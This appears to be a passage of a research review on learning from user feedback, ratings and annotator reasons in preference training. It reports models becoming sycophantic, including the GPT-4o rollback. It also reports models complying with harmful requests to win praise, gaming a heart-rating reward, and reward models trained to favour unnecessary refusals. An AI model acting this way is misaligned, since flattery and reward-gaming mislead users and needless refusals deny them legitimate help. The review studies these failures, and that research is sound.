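The 35.9% figure is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's reported accuracy is 41.6% when it only has to separate feedback from no feedback, and 55.4% when it also has to separate praise from complaints. That can't be right if both figures cover the same answers, because any answer that is correct on the harder task is also correct on the easier one. On the harder task, the model reportedly found 58% of complaints, but only 30% of the messages it labeled as complaints were complaints. By either set of figures,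 a dataset built this way would miss many complaints and include many messages that aren't feedback.

### Why praise is a risky signal

A developer who rewards replies that users praised may reward some harmful ones. Liu and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of 6,000 user messages and found that, in both datasets, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found that users often praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users also seemed to use praise to encourage a model to keep producing harmful material.

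The pattern differs between LMSYS and WildChat. Requests were scored from 0 to 1 on how specific, complex and realistic they were. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, they averaged 0.33, compared with 0.31 for random requests. People who come to a site to test models probably praise different things from people who want help with a task.

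Training on complaints can also penalize a model for behaving well, as when a user objects to a correct refusal. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu and colleagues examined, and were about equally common before praise and complaints, so they can't explain most complaints. But even a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 replies labelled by the user's reaction, after correcting about 572 labels (0.3%) where the user had complained about a justified refusal. With the corrections, the smaller version of their model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them.

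The corrections made the reward model much better at identifying when to refuse, but they also made it favour many unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests, the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

### Training on the content of complaints

When users complain about a reply, they often explain how to improve it. Liu and colleagues tested whether this information helps in training. They took requests whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once with only the request and once with the original reply and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. As a control, they did the same with new answers to randomly chosen requests.

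The researchers used two benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, written for the test and averaging 92 tokens. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users, averaging 499 tokens. The researchers used 500 of these requests.

| Source and new answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
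| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score in every comparison, by 4 to 20 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came simply from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since training on its answers to random requests also produced large gains.

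Choosing requests that had drawn complaints, without showing the complaint, didn't reliably help either. The paper reports that this beat random requests in three of four MT-Bench comparisons, but its scores show an advantage in only two, both for Vicuna. On WildBench, random requests were as good or better.

The researchers also tried KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. They used it to encourage replies that users had praised and discourage replies that users had complained about. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

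#### Why the two tests disagree

Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help with easy questions but not with hard ones. Their other explanation is that users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, while training on complaints teaches a model to infer what users haven't said.

The baker's conversation shows how this could happen. Her first message says only that her loaves are dense. Suppose she gets general advice and complains that it doesn't fit around her job. A new answer that addresses her complaint might give an evening schedule. But training pairs that answer with her first message, which doesn't mention a job, so the model learns to guess details the user hasn't given. Guessing may help when a question is short and vague, but it's a poor habit when the user has already given 500 tokens of instructions.

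A further test fits the second explanation. The researchers had a reward model compare answers written with the user's complaint to fresh attempts by the same model. When the reward model saw only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it also saw the complaint, it preferred that answer in 48% and 44% of cases, so the complaint still gave no advantage.

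### More favourable results

#### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 check WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted, such as "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new reply with that summary as an instruction. The new reply became the preferred one in each pair, and the reply the user had complained about became the rejected one. Because some users want harmful material, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to keep its replies safe and used a moderation tool to remove some conversations. The process produced 20,281 preference pairs.

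They trained three small models on the preferred replies and then on the preference pairs with DPO. The length-controlled win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%, and its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. But training on new GPT-4 replies to UltraFeedback prompts, with no user feedback, raised the same scores to 32.5% and 30.5%. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 with the UltraFeedback data (40.6%) than with the user feedback data (39.4%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from GPT-4's writing and from preference training in general.

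User feedback had a clearer advantage when Qwen 2 wrote both replies itself, with 36.1% on Arena-Hard compared with 29.2% for UltraFeedback. The two datasets also used different prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complaints. A fairer control would use the same WildChat requests without the summaries, as Liu and colleagues did.

Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often preferred an ordinary answer to one written for the user's stated preferences, unless they gave GPT-4 those preferences as a checklist. This resembles the reward model's behaviour in Liu and colleagues' test. An evaluation that omits what the user wanted may miss an improvement the user would notice.

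#### Rewriting with and without the user's feedback

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own replies using the user's follow-up message, then trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. They included a control in which the model wrote a new reply without seeing the follow-up.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Personalised test |
|---|---|---|---|
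| None | 20.9% | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 34.7% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 35.2% | 51.2% | 52.0% |

The follow-up added about a point or less on the standard benchmarks, but almost six points on the personalised test, in which an AI judge considered the same user's earlier conversations. What users write seems more useful for learning what each of them wants than for improving a model in general. The personalised result still needs confirmation from human judges. In a small human study, participants preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons, but the researchers didn't report a human comparison with the control.

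Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard revisions that scored lower than the original reply, along with other low-quality pairs. Training with this filter improved results by around 20 points on both kinds of test, compared with about 3 points without it. The reward model was trained on ordinary preference data, so the method still depends on the kind of labels that user feedback was supposed to replace.

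#### Complaints as examples of what to avoid

Wang and colleagues' DRIFT method builds preference pairs in which the rejected reply is one from WildFeedback that drew a complaint and the preferred reply is a new one from the model being trained. On WildBench, where Liu and colleagues found losses, DRIFT raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 48.7 to 51.7 and that of the 14B version from 55.1 to 58.3.

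For comparison, Wang and colleagues used replies that had satisfied users as the preferred ones and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. This lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. The drop doesn't prove that praise is a misleading training signal, because the satisfying replies came from older GPT models and the training may have taught a newer model to imitate an older one.

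DRIFT may also succeed because the logged replies it trains the model to avoid came from an older model. Wang and colleagues also applied it to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores, rather than users' complaints, determined which replies were rejected. The smaller model reached 50.9 and the larger one 59.3, gains about as large as those from real complaints. Hiding the complaint from the model when it wrote its new reply also made little difference. DRIFT may therefore work mainly because it pairs weak old replies with better new ones.

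#### Learning from the follow-up directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a second reply altogether. Their method measures how the user's follow-up message, o, changes the model's view of the reply it follows. For each token y_i in the reply, they calculate

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ),

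where x is the conversation up to that reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.15, A_i is −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". If the follow-up is about something unrelated, the probabilities hardly change, so training hardly changes the model.

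The gains on general benchmarks were mostly modest. After training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, Qwen 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With the same number of random WildChat conversations, it reached 50.7%, and its score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts fell slightly instead of rising. The smaller Qwen 3 4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but lost about a point on the difficult prompts. Training that model only to imitate the logged replies lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 18.9%, which again shows how outdated those replies are.

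Personalisation worked better here too. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who consistently wanted short, casual answers, Qwen 3 4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. Real users are less consistent. The researchers also warn that their method can't distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

#### What accounts for the difference

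| Study | Selection and filtering | Models trained | Source of the better reply | Effect of the feedback's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini finds complaints | Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Mostly better on MT-Bench, worse on WildBench |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 applies 18 criteria, with safety measures | Phi 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2 | GPT-4 or the model itself | No control on the same requests |
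| Jin and colleagues | A reward model removes poor revisions | Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | Small on standard tests, larger on a personalised one |
| Wang and colleagues | WildFeedback's complaints | Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | The model itself | Small on WildBench |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | WildFeedback or random conversations | Qwen 3, Olmo 3 | None needed | No control with unrelated follow-ups |

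The results conflict less than the main findings suggest, because the studies make different comparisons. The favourable studies mostly compare a trained model with the same model before training, and Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning usually produced an improvement by that measure too. But Liu and colleagues also compare training that uses the complaint with training that doesn't. In the other studies, the advantage from using the complaint is either small on general benchmarks or unknown.

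Filtering probably explains part of what remains, because Liu and colleagues kept new answers without checking that they improved on a fresh attempt. The training method may also matter, since Liu's group trained models only to imitate the new answer, while Shi, Jin, Wang and their colleagues also used a rejected reply. No study has varied the filter, the training method and the benchmark separately on the same conversations.

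### Ratings as a reward in deployed chatbots

Developers don't have to interpret a message when users leave explicit ratings, but they still have to decide what a missing rating means. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would get a heart. They counted every reply without a heart as negative, although most users never leave a heart on replies they like. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users left hearts.

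Hearts can be a poor training target even when a reward model predicts them well. The researchers combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting chatbots with real users. Giving hearts a small weight raised their frequency by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, and their tone became noticeably more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

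#### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update it discusses added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

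OpenAI doesn't go as far as saying that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't give the weight of the new signal, say which change mattered most, or report results from training the model without the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI says it already used ratings to teach its models, but it doesn't explain how the new signal differed. There, it attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how users' interactions change over time. Ratings of single replies can easily miss such changes.

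The same kind of feedback also made the problem harder to catch. Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on those ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

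## The reasons annotators give for their choices

A preference label records which reply the annotator preferred but not why. In the baker's pair, the annotator preferred the short reply A to the six-step reply B. One annotator might explain this choice by writing, "B has her shaping dough at ten, when she is at work." Another might write, "B is too long and corrects itself halfway."

A model trained on the first reason would learn to check its advice against what the user has said, and one trained on the second would learn to be brief. The label is the same for both reasons. A reward model that gives one point for fitting the baker's schedule scores A one point above B, and so does one that gives a point for brevity, so both have a loss of 0.31 on this pair. The two models will rank replies differently when the reply that fits the user's schedule is also the longer one.

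### What people write when asked

Two large public datasets now include human-written reasons. In Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied replies, annotators explained 44% of their comparisons, producing roughly 100,000 explanations. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA asked annotators to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words. Having to write a reason may also make annotators more careful, as in InterMT.

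NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for words associated with five qualities. The table shows the share of justifications with at least one such word.

| Quality | All of HelpSteer3-Preference | Science | Code | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Length and detail | 31.2% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 46.5% |
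| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Average length in characters | 215 | 223 | 247 | 483 |

Annotators for the older dataset were not limited to one or two sentences, and they mentioned every quality more often. A short justification that omits correctness is therefore poor evidence that the annotator ignored it.

The instructions also shape what people write. The software engineers, who had extra instructions about code comments, mentioned length and detail more than other annotators did. All annotators were told in the guidelines that length should rarely affect the ranking directly, yet almost a third of justifications mention length or detail. Some annotators may have given length too much weight, but words like "detailed" and "comprehensive" can also describe content. The word lists are crude in other ways too, such as counting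 "easier to understand" towards correctness because "understand" is on that list.

### Adding a reason to the loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, extend DPO so that the model learns from the label and the reason together. They split the joint probability into two parts:

P(A preferred, reason | x) = P(A preferred | x) × P(reason | x, A preferred).

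Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first part becomes the DPO loss, and the second becomes the ordinary loss for learning to write a text:

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(reason | x, A preferred to B).

The number γ sets how much the reason counts. The added term doesn't directly change the probability of either reply. It can help only because the same parameters produce both explanations and replies. A model that learns to explain why a schedule clash is bad may therefore also become less likely to propose one.

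The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Orca, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4o compare its replies with those it gave before preference training. With DPO, the model needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate. With reasons added, it needed only 3,000, and its win rate eventually passed 66%. However, each pair had more text to process.

Training with reasons also made replies much shorter. On Orca, the DPO model's replies were more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons, even though the dataset's preferred replies were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Just and colleagues observed that reasons mentioning conciseness reduced length considerably. This suggests that the reasons taught the model to be brief, which the DPO model had failed to learn from the labels.

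To test whether the content of the reasons matters, the researchers shuffled detailed reasons among the pairs, so that each explained the choice in a different pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on general reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. Models trained on good reasons beat plain DPO only about 60% of the time, so training on these bad reasons was probably worse than training without reasons.

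The researchers used language models to write all of these reasons for the labels, and explanations from three small models worked about equally well. The experiment shows that relevant explanations can help training, but not whether human-written ones would help more.

### Rewarding a judge for human reasons

Several experiments from 2026 use annotators' reasons to train generative reward models, which write an assessment of two replies before choosing the better one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) used GPT-5 to split the annotators' reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points and discard vague ones. Another model then checked which points appeared in a reward model's assessment. Each point in the assessment could match only one human point, so a single broad remark couldn't get credit for several.

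During training, the reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the human label, otherwise 0) × rationale score.

The rationale score is higher when the reward model's assessment includes more of the annotators' reasons and lists them first. Suppose annotators gave two reasons for preferring reply A: the ten o'clock clash and the correction halfway through. If the model writes "B is longer" and then mentions the clash, half of its first two points match. That 0.5 is divided by the number of annota­tors' reasons, two, to give a score of 0.25. Mentioning the clash first would raise the score to 0.5. Training on verdicts alone would give the full reward of 1 in both cases, as long as the model chose A.

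The table compares the two kinds of training on the same data.

| Reward model | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Verdict and human reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B | Verdict and human reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

A chatbot trained with the larger reward model also scored higher on creative writing in a newer version of Arena-Hard, with 69.1% compared with 62.0% when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone. On difficult prompts, the gain of about 2 points was within the margin of error.

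This is good evidence that checking a reward model's reasons improves its verdicts, but weaker evidence that people have to write those reasons. A fair test of that would also train a reward model on machine-written reasons in the same form. Training failed when it rewarded only the reasons, because the model then gave verdicts that didn't follow from its assessment.

Cost and imperfect matching limit the approach. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes good human critiques as difficult and expensive to collect, and reports that its measure of similarity between human and model critiques was accurate only 85.7% of the time.

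### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse while its verdicts improve. Wang and colleagues found that the share of human points in the judge's assessments fell from 25% to 21% after training on verdicts alone, but rose to 37% when they also rewarded human reasons. On creative writing, which different annotators had judged, the share fell from 24% to 17% with verdicts alone and rose only to 25% when reasons were also rewarded. Rewarding reasons therefore prevented a decline on this unfamiliar material but brought little improvement.

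Training on verdicts alone also made the assessments less comparative, with 62% of the points praising one reply without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Two further experiments on HelpSteer3 data found the same pattern. In *RightDiff* (2026), training on verdicts raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the judge found 54.1% of the key human reasons, down from 68.3%. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but so did a measure of correct verdicts with unsound reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

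These measures depend on the human reasons being reasonably complete. Annotators had only a sentence or two to explain their choices, and a judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that no annotator mentioned. The best of 19 models that the Alibaba team tested found only about 40% of the human points. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many of one annotator's points another annotator would mention.

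A judge's verdict can also conflict with its own reasons. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, had a model write several assessments of each pair of answers, then trained it with DPO to favour those with the correct verdict. As training continued, the verdicts became more accurate. GPT-4o rated the reasons as more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. In one example, the judge described a wrong calculation as "straightforward and accurate" and then correctly chose the other answer.

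Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasons because only the verdicts affected the training signal. Their finding that the reasons became more correct doesn't contradict the later results, because a reason such as "B is more detailed" can be true of a reply and still leave out the fault that decided people's choice.

### Learning how one annotator explains

Reasons might also help to distinguish lasting differences between annotators from chance variation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people have recognisable ways of explaining their judgements. It used two datasets in which the same four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one dataset they judged whether one sentence supported or contradicted the other, and in the second they rated how closely the two sentences matched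 in meaning.

On the first task, the best classifier identified the right annotator from a single explanation only 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the numerical representations of 50 explanations by one person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each item and leaves the annotator's habits.

The researchers then trained a separate version of a small language model to imitate each annotator. They first fine-tuned it on that person's labels and explanations, then used DPO with the target annotator's response as preferred and another annotator's response to the same item as rejected. The rejected response was less typical of the target annotator, not wrong. For the first task, both responses in a pair had the same label, so the model had to learn from differences in explanation.

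This second step made the imitations somewhat easier to recognise. With Qwen 3 4B, an AI judge matched single responses to the right annotator 32.8% of the time on the first task, up from 30.0% after fine-tuning alone. On the second task, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.0%. Two people also evaluated 50 examples from the first task for coherence, use of the input, compatibility with the annotator's real explanation, and similarity to that annotator's style and perspective. Both ranked the full method above fine-tuning and fine-tuning above prompting, and they agreed on 82.8% of judgements.

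Some of what the models learned is writing habit, such as sentence length or frequent use of "might". Annotators remained almost perfectly recognisable after Chen and colleagues removed the components that simple style measures could predict, but they don't claim to have isolated a pure reasoning style. The study also covers only four people per task, each with hundreds of explanations, and doesn't include chatbot replies. A preference dataset with thousands of occasional annotators wouldn't have enough text from each person for the same analysis.

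### Reasons for choices people didn't make

A stable way of explaining choices doesn't prove that the explanations are true. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences that didn't exist.

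Wu tested for a similar effect in preference annotation. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed participants the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected in only 9% of these 200 trials.

In one example, a participant chose a reply that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, or reasons too vague to link to either reply.

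The 91% failure rate probably overstates how often people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the reply was not their choice. Someone who noticed something odd but only criticised the reply would count as fooled. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in their explanations or in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. The swaps took place after participants had given their labels.

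For training, it matters most whether a reason is true and relevant. The ten o'clock step clashes with the baker's job whether or not the annotator noticed the clash before choosing, and a developer can check this against the conversation. The greater risk is that an annotator chooses a reply for its length and then gives accuracy as the reason. Training on that label would still reward length, and the explanation would hide the bias from reviewers.

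### Watching annotators read

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis and colleagues recorded how 300 people read pairs of responses before choosing between them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The software blurred the text, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. After each choice, they also picked a reason from a list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise".

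Participants reread a section in 54% of trials, most often in the reply they eventually chose. Annotators who agreed were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to switch back and forth between the two replies. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Rereading might reflect care and switching might reflect indecision, but harder pairs could produce both slow reading and disagreement.

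People often skipped the ends of replies, especially those they rejected. This would be a problem with the baker's pair, because reply B's scheduling mistake is in its last step. An annotator who stopped at step four could choose B and explain that it was more thorough, and no one reading the explanation could tell that the annotator hadn't finished the reply.

A reading record can rule out some explanations for a choice. If the annotator never uncovered the last step, for example, that step can't have influenced the choice. But the record can't show how annotators interpreted what they read. Of the participants who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last, but they may have been deciding, checking a decision or looking for a way to justify it. The mouse method also slows reading, so people may skip less or more than they would in ordinary annotation.

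### When a plain label is enough

A model can learn what annotators value from labels alone if the dataset has enough variety. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs, the reply that suits the user's situation is also the shorter one. Annotators' choices in the other 100 pairs can show which quality they care about. If the two qualities always occur together, more labels won't show which one matters to annotators, but their stated reasons can.

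An experiment by Ye and colleagues fits this account. They altered a share of their training pairs so that the correct answer to a maths problem was also longer or had a particular format, then tested judges on pairs with the pattern reversed. When more than about a third of training pairs were altered for length, or about a fifth for format, judges trained to write reasons were less affected by the bias than judges trained only to give verdicts. The two kinds of judge did about equally well on ordinary test pairs.

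*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, also concludes that plain labels are often enough for broad training. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, one annotator's choice provided most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the written reason added little. But the annotator's own vote is part of that majority, so even if three people voted at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time.

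The survey also found that annotators' reasons predicted how strongly they preferred a reply. This may be partly circular too, because NVIDIA told annotators to begin each justification by saying whether one reply was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Unless the researchers removed those openings, the text used to predict the strength of a preference already stated it.

A plain label is the better choice when a program can check the answer, or when the replies differ in only one important way. Reasons are more useful when several differences could explain the choice, or when annotators disagree and the developer needs to know whether someone misread the conversation. Developers don't need reasons for every pair. *EnGRICH* (2026) turned human critiques into general criteria and applied them to pairs that had only labels, which improved results across seven tests of reward models.

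## Reasoning style in responses: effects on raters and on trained models

The six numbered steps and the mid-course correction in the baker's reply B could sway the annotator who judges the pair. A model trained on replies like B could also learn to write that way, whether or not it learns to reason better.

### Arguments for and against an answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe et al., 2025) tested whether a written argument changes how plausible people find an answer. The study used one correct and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions from two public tests of everyday reasoning, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is "bedroom", and GPT-4o argued against it by saying that many people share a bedroom.

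People recruited online rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after seeing the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw the same answers without arguments. The table shows the average ratings and the gap between correct and wrong answers.

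| Arguments shown | Social IQA, correct | Social IQA, wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA, correct | CommonsenseQA, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Reading an argument for an answer made raters find it more plausible if it was wrong and less plausible if it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it. In every condition, the gap in average plausibility between correct and wrong answers shrank by a quarter to a half. Correct answers still averaged higher, but more individual raters would probably choose the wrong one when the gap is smaller.

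The length of an argument hardly affected how far ratings moved, so a preference for longer text doesn't fully explain the effect. The experiment had no condition with neutral text, so it didn't test whether any extra text makes people less sure and keeps them away from the ends of the scale. That could explain why ratings of correct answers fell, but not why arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings.

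### Reasoning traces and trust

Showing a model's reasoning trace can make people accept more of its answers without making them much better at spotting wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants accepted 64.5% of answers as correct when they saw the trace and 58.5% when they saw a summary of it. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9% were wrong with the trace and 43.6% with the summary.

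This share was lowest when participants saw points both for and against the answer. The ratings Palta and colleagues collected only partly support two-sided explanations. Showing both arguments instead of only the one in favour widened the rating gap between correct and wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, but not on Social IQA.

People may accept flawed reasoning because they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which reasoning chains contained deliberate errors. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

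Visible self-correction seems to affect people differently. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, but most of the others said understanding the reasoning made them more confident. One annotator might therefore see the correction in reply B as care, while another might see it as a sign that the chatbot is unreliable.

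### Stories from reasoning models

A model's reasoning can also change its final text even when readers never see the trace. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. Both stories in a pair were written from the same premise, one by a reasoning model and the other by an older or more conventional model.

The students preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60.0% of comparisons at GPT-5's automatic setting and 62.9% at its high-effort setting. They preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's in only 42.9%. The DeepSeek pair is the better test of reasoning because R1 is a version of V3 with further training, whereas the two GPT models differ in many ways. But that comparison covers only 20 pairs of stories, and its 95% interval, from 33.7% to 50.9%, includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

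Agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. Two students judging the same pair chose the same story only 53.8% of the time. Some of this disagreement could come from mistakes, but some must reflect differences in taste, because one student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%, a difference too large to be chance. The students couldn't declare a tie and never saw a pair twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from students judging inconsistently.

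An AI judge, by contrast, preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. It rated stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, and the reasoning models tended to write shorter sentences. Training on this judge's labels could therefore push a model towards a style that these readers didn't consistently prefer.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent figure for length. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the answers were almost equally long to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

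Some of the advantage of longer answers probably reflects differences between the chatbots, since several of the weaker ones wrote very short answers. Once the researchers controlled for formatting and for which chatbot wrote each answer, longer answers had no clear advantage in the first round of voting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made a similar adjustment for about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. They added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

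P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(m_A − m_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f).

Here m is a score for the model that wrote the reply, Δ_f is the difference between the replies in feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is that feature's association with winning. Replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The increase was 16.8% for more varied vocabulary and 8.3% for greater length. If two replies are otherwise evenly matched, 11.0% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 52.6%.

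These associations don't show whether style misled the voters, because a model may also use bold text and varied vocabulary in its better answers. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of capability no better than the original did. If style had only been a source of bias, the adjustment might have improved the match.

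Length matters less in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for preferred replies and 940 for rejected ones. But RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight preference for length, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The paper also cites two attempts to remove this preference from reward models. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, presumably because some of the extra length was useful.

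The case for treating length as a bias is stronger in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred clinical answers were longer, but preference was negatively associated with qualities critical to safety.

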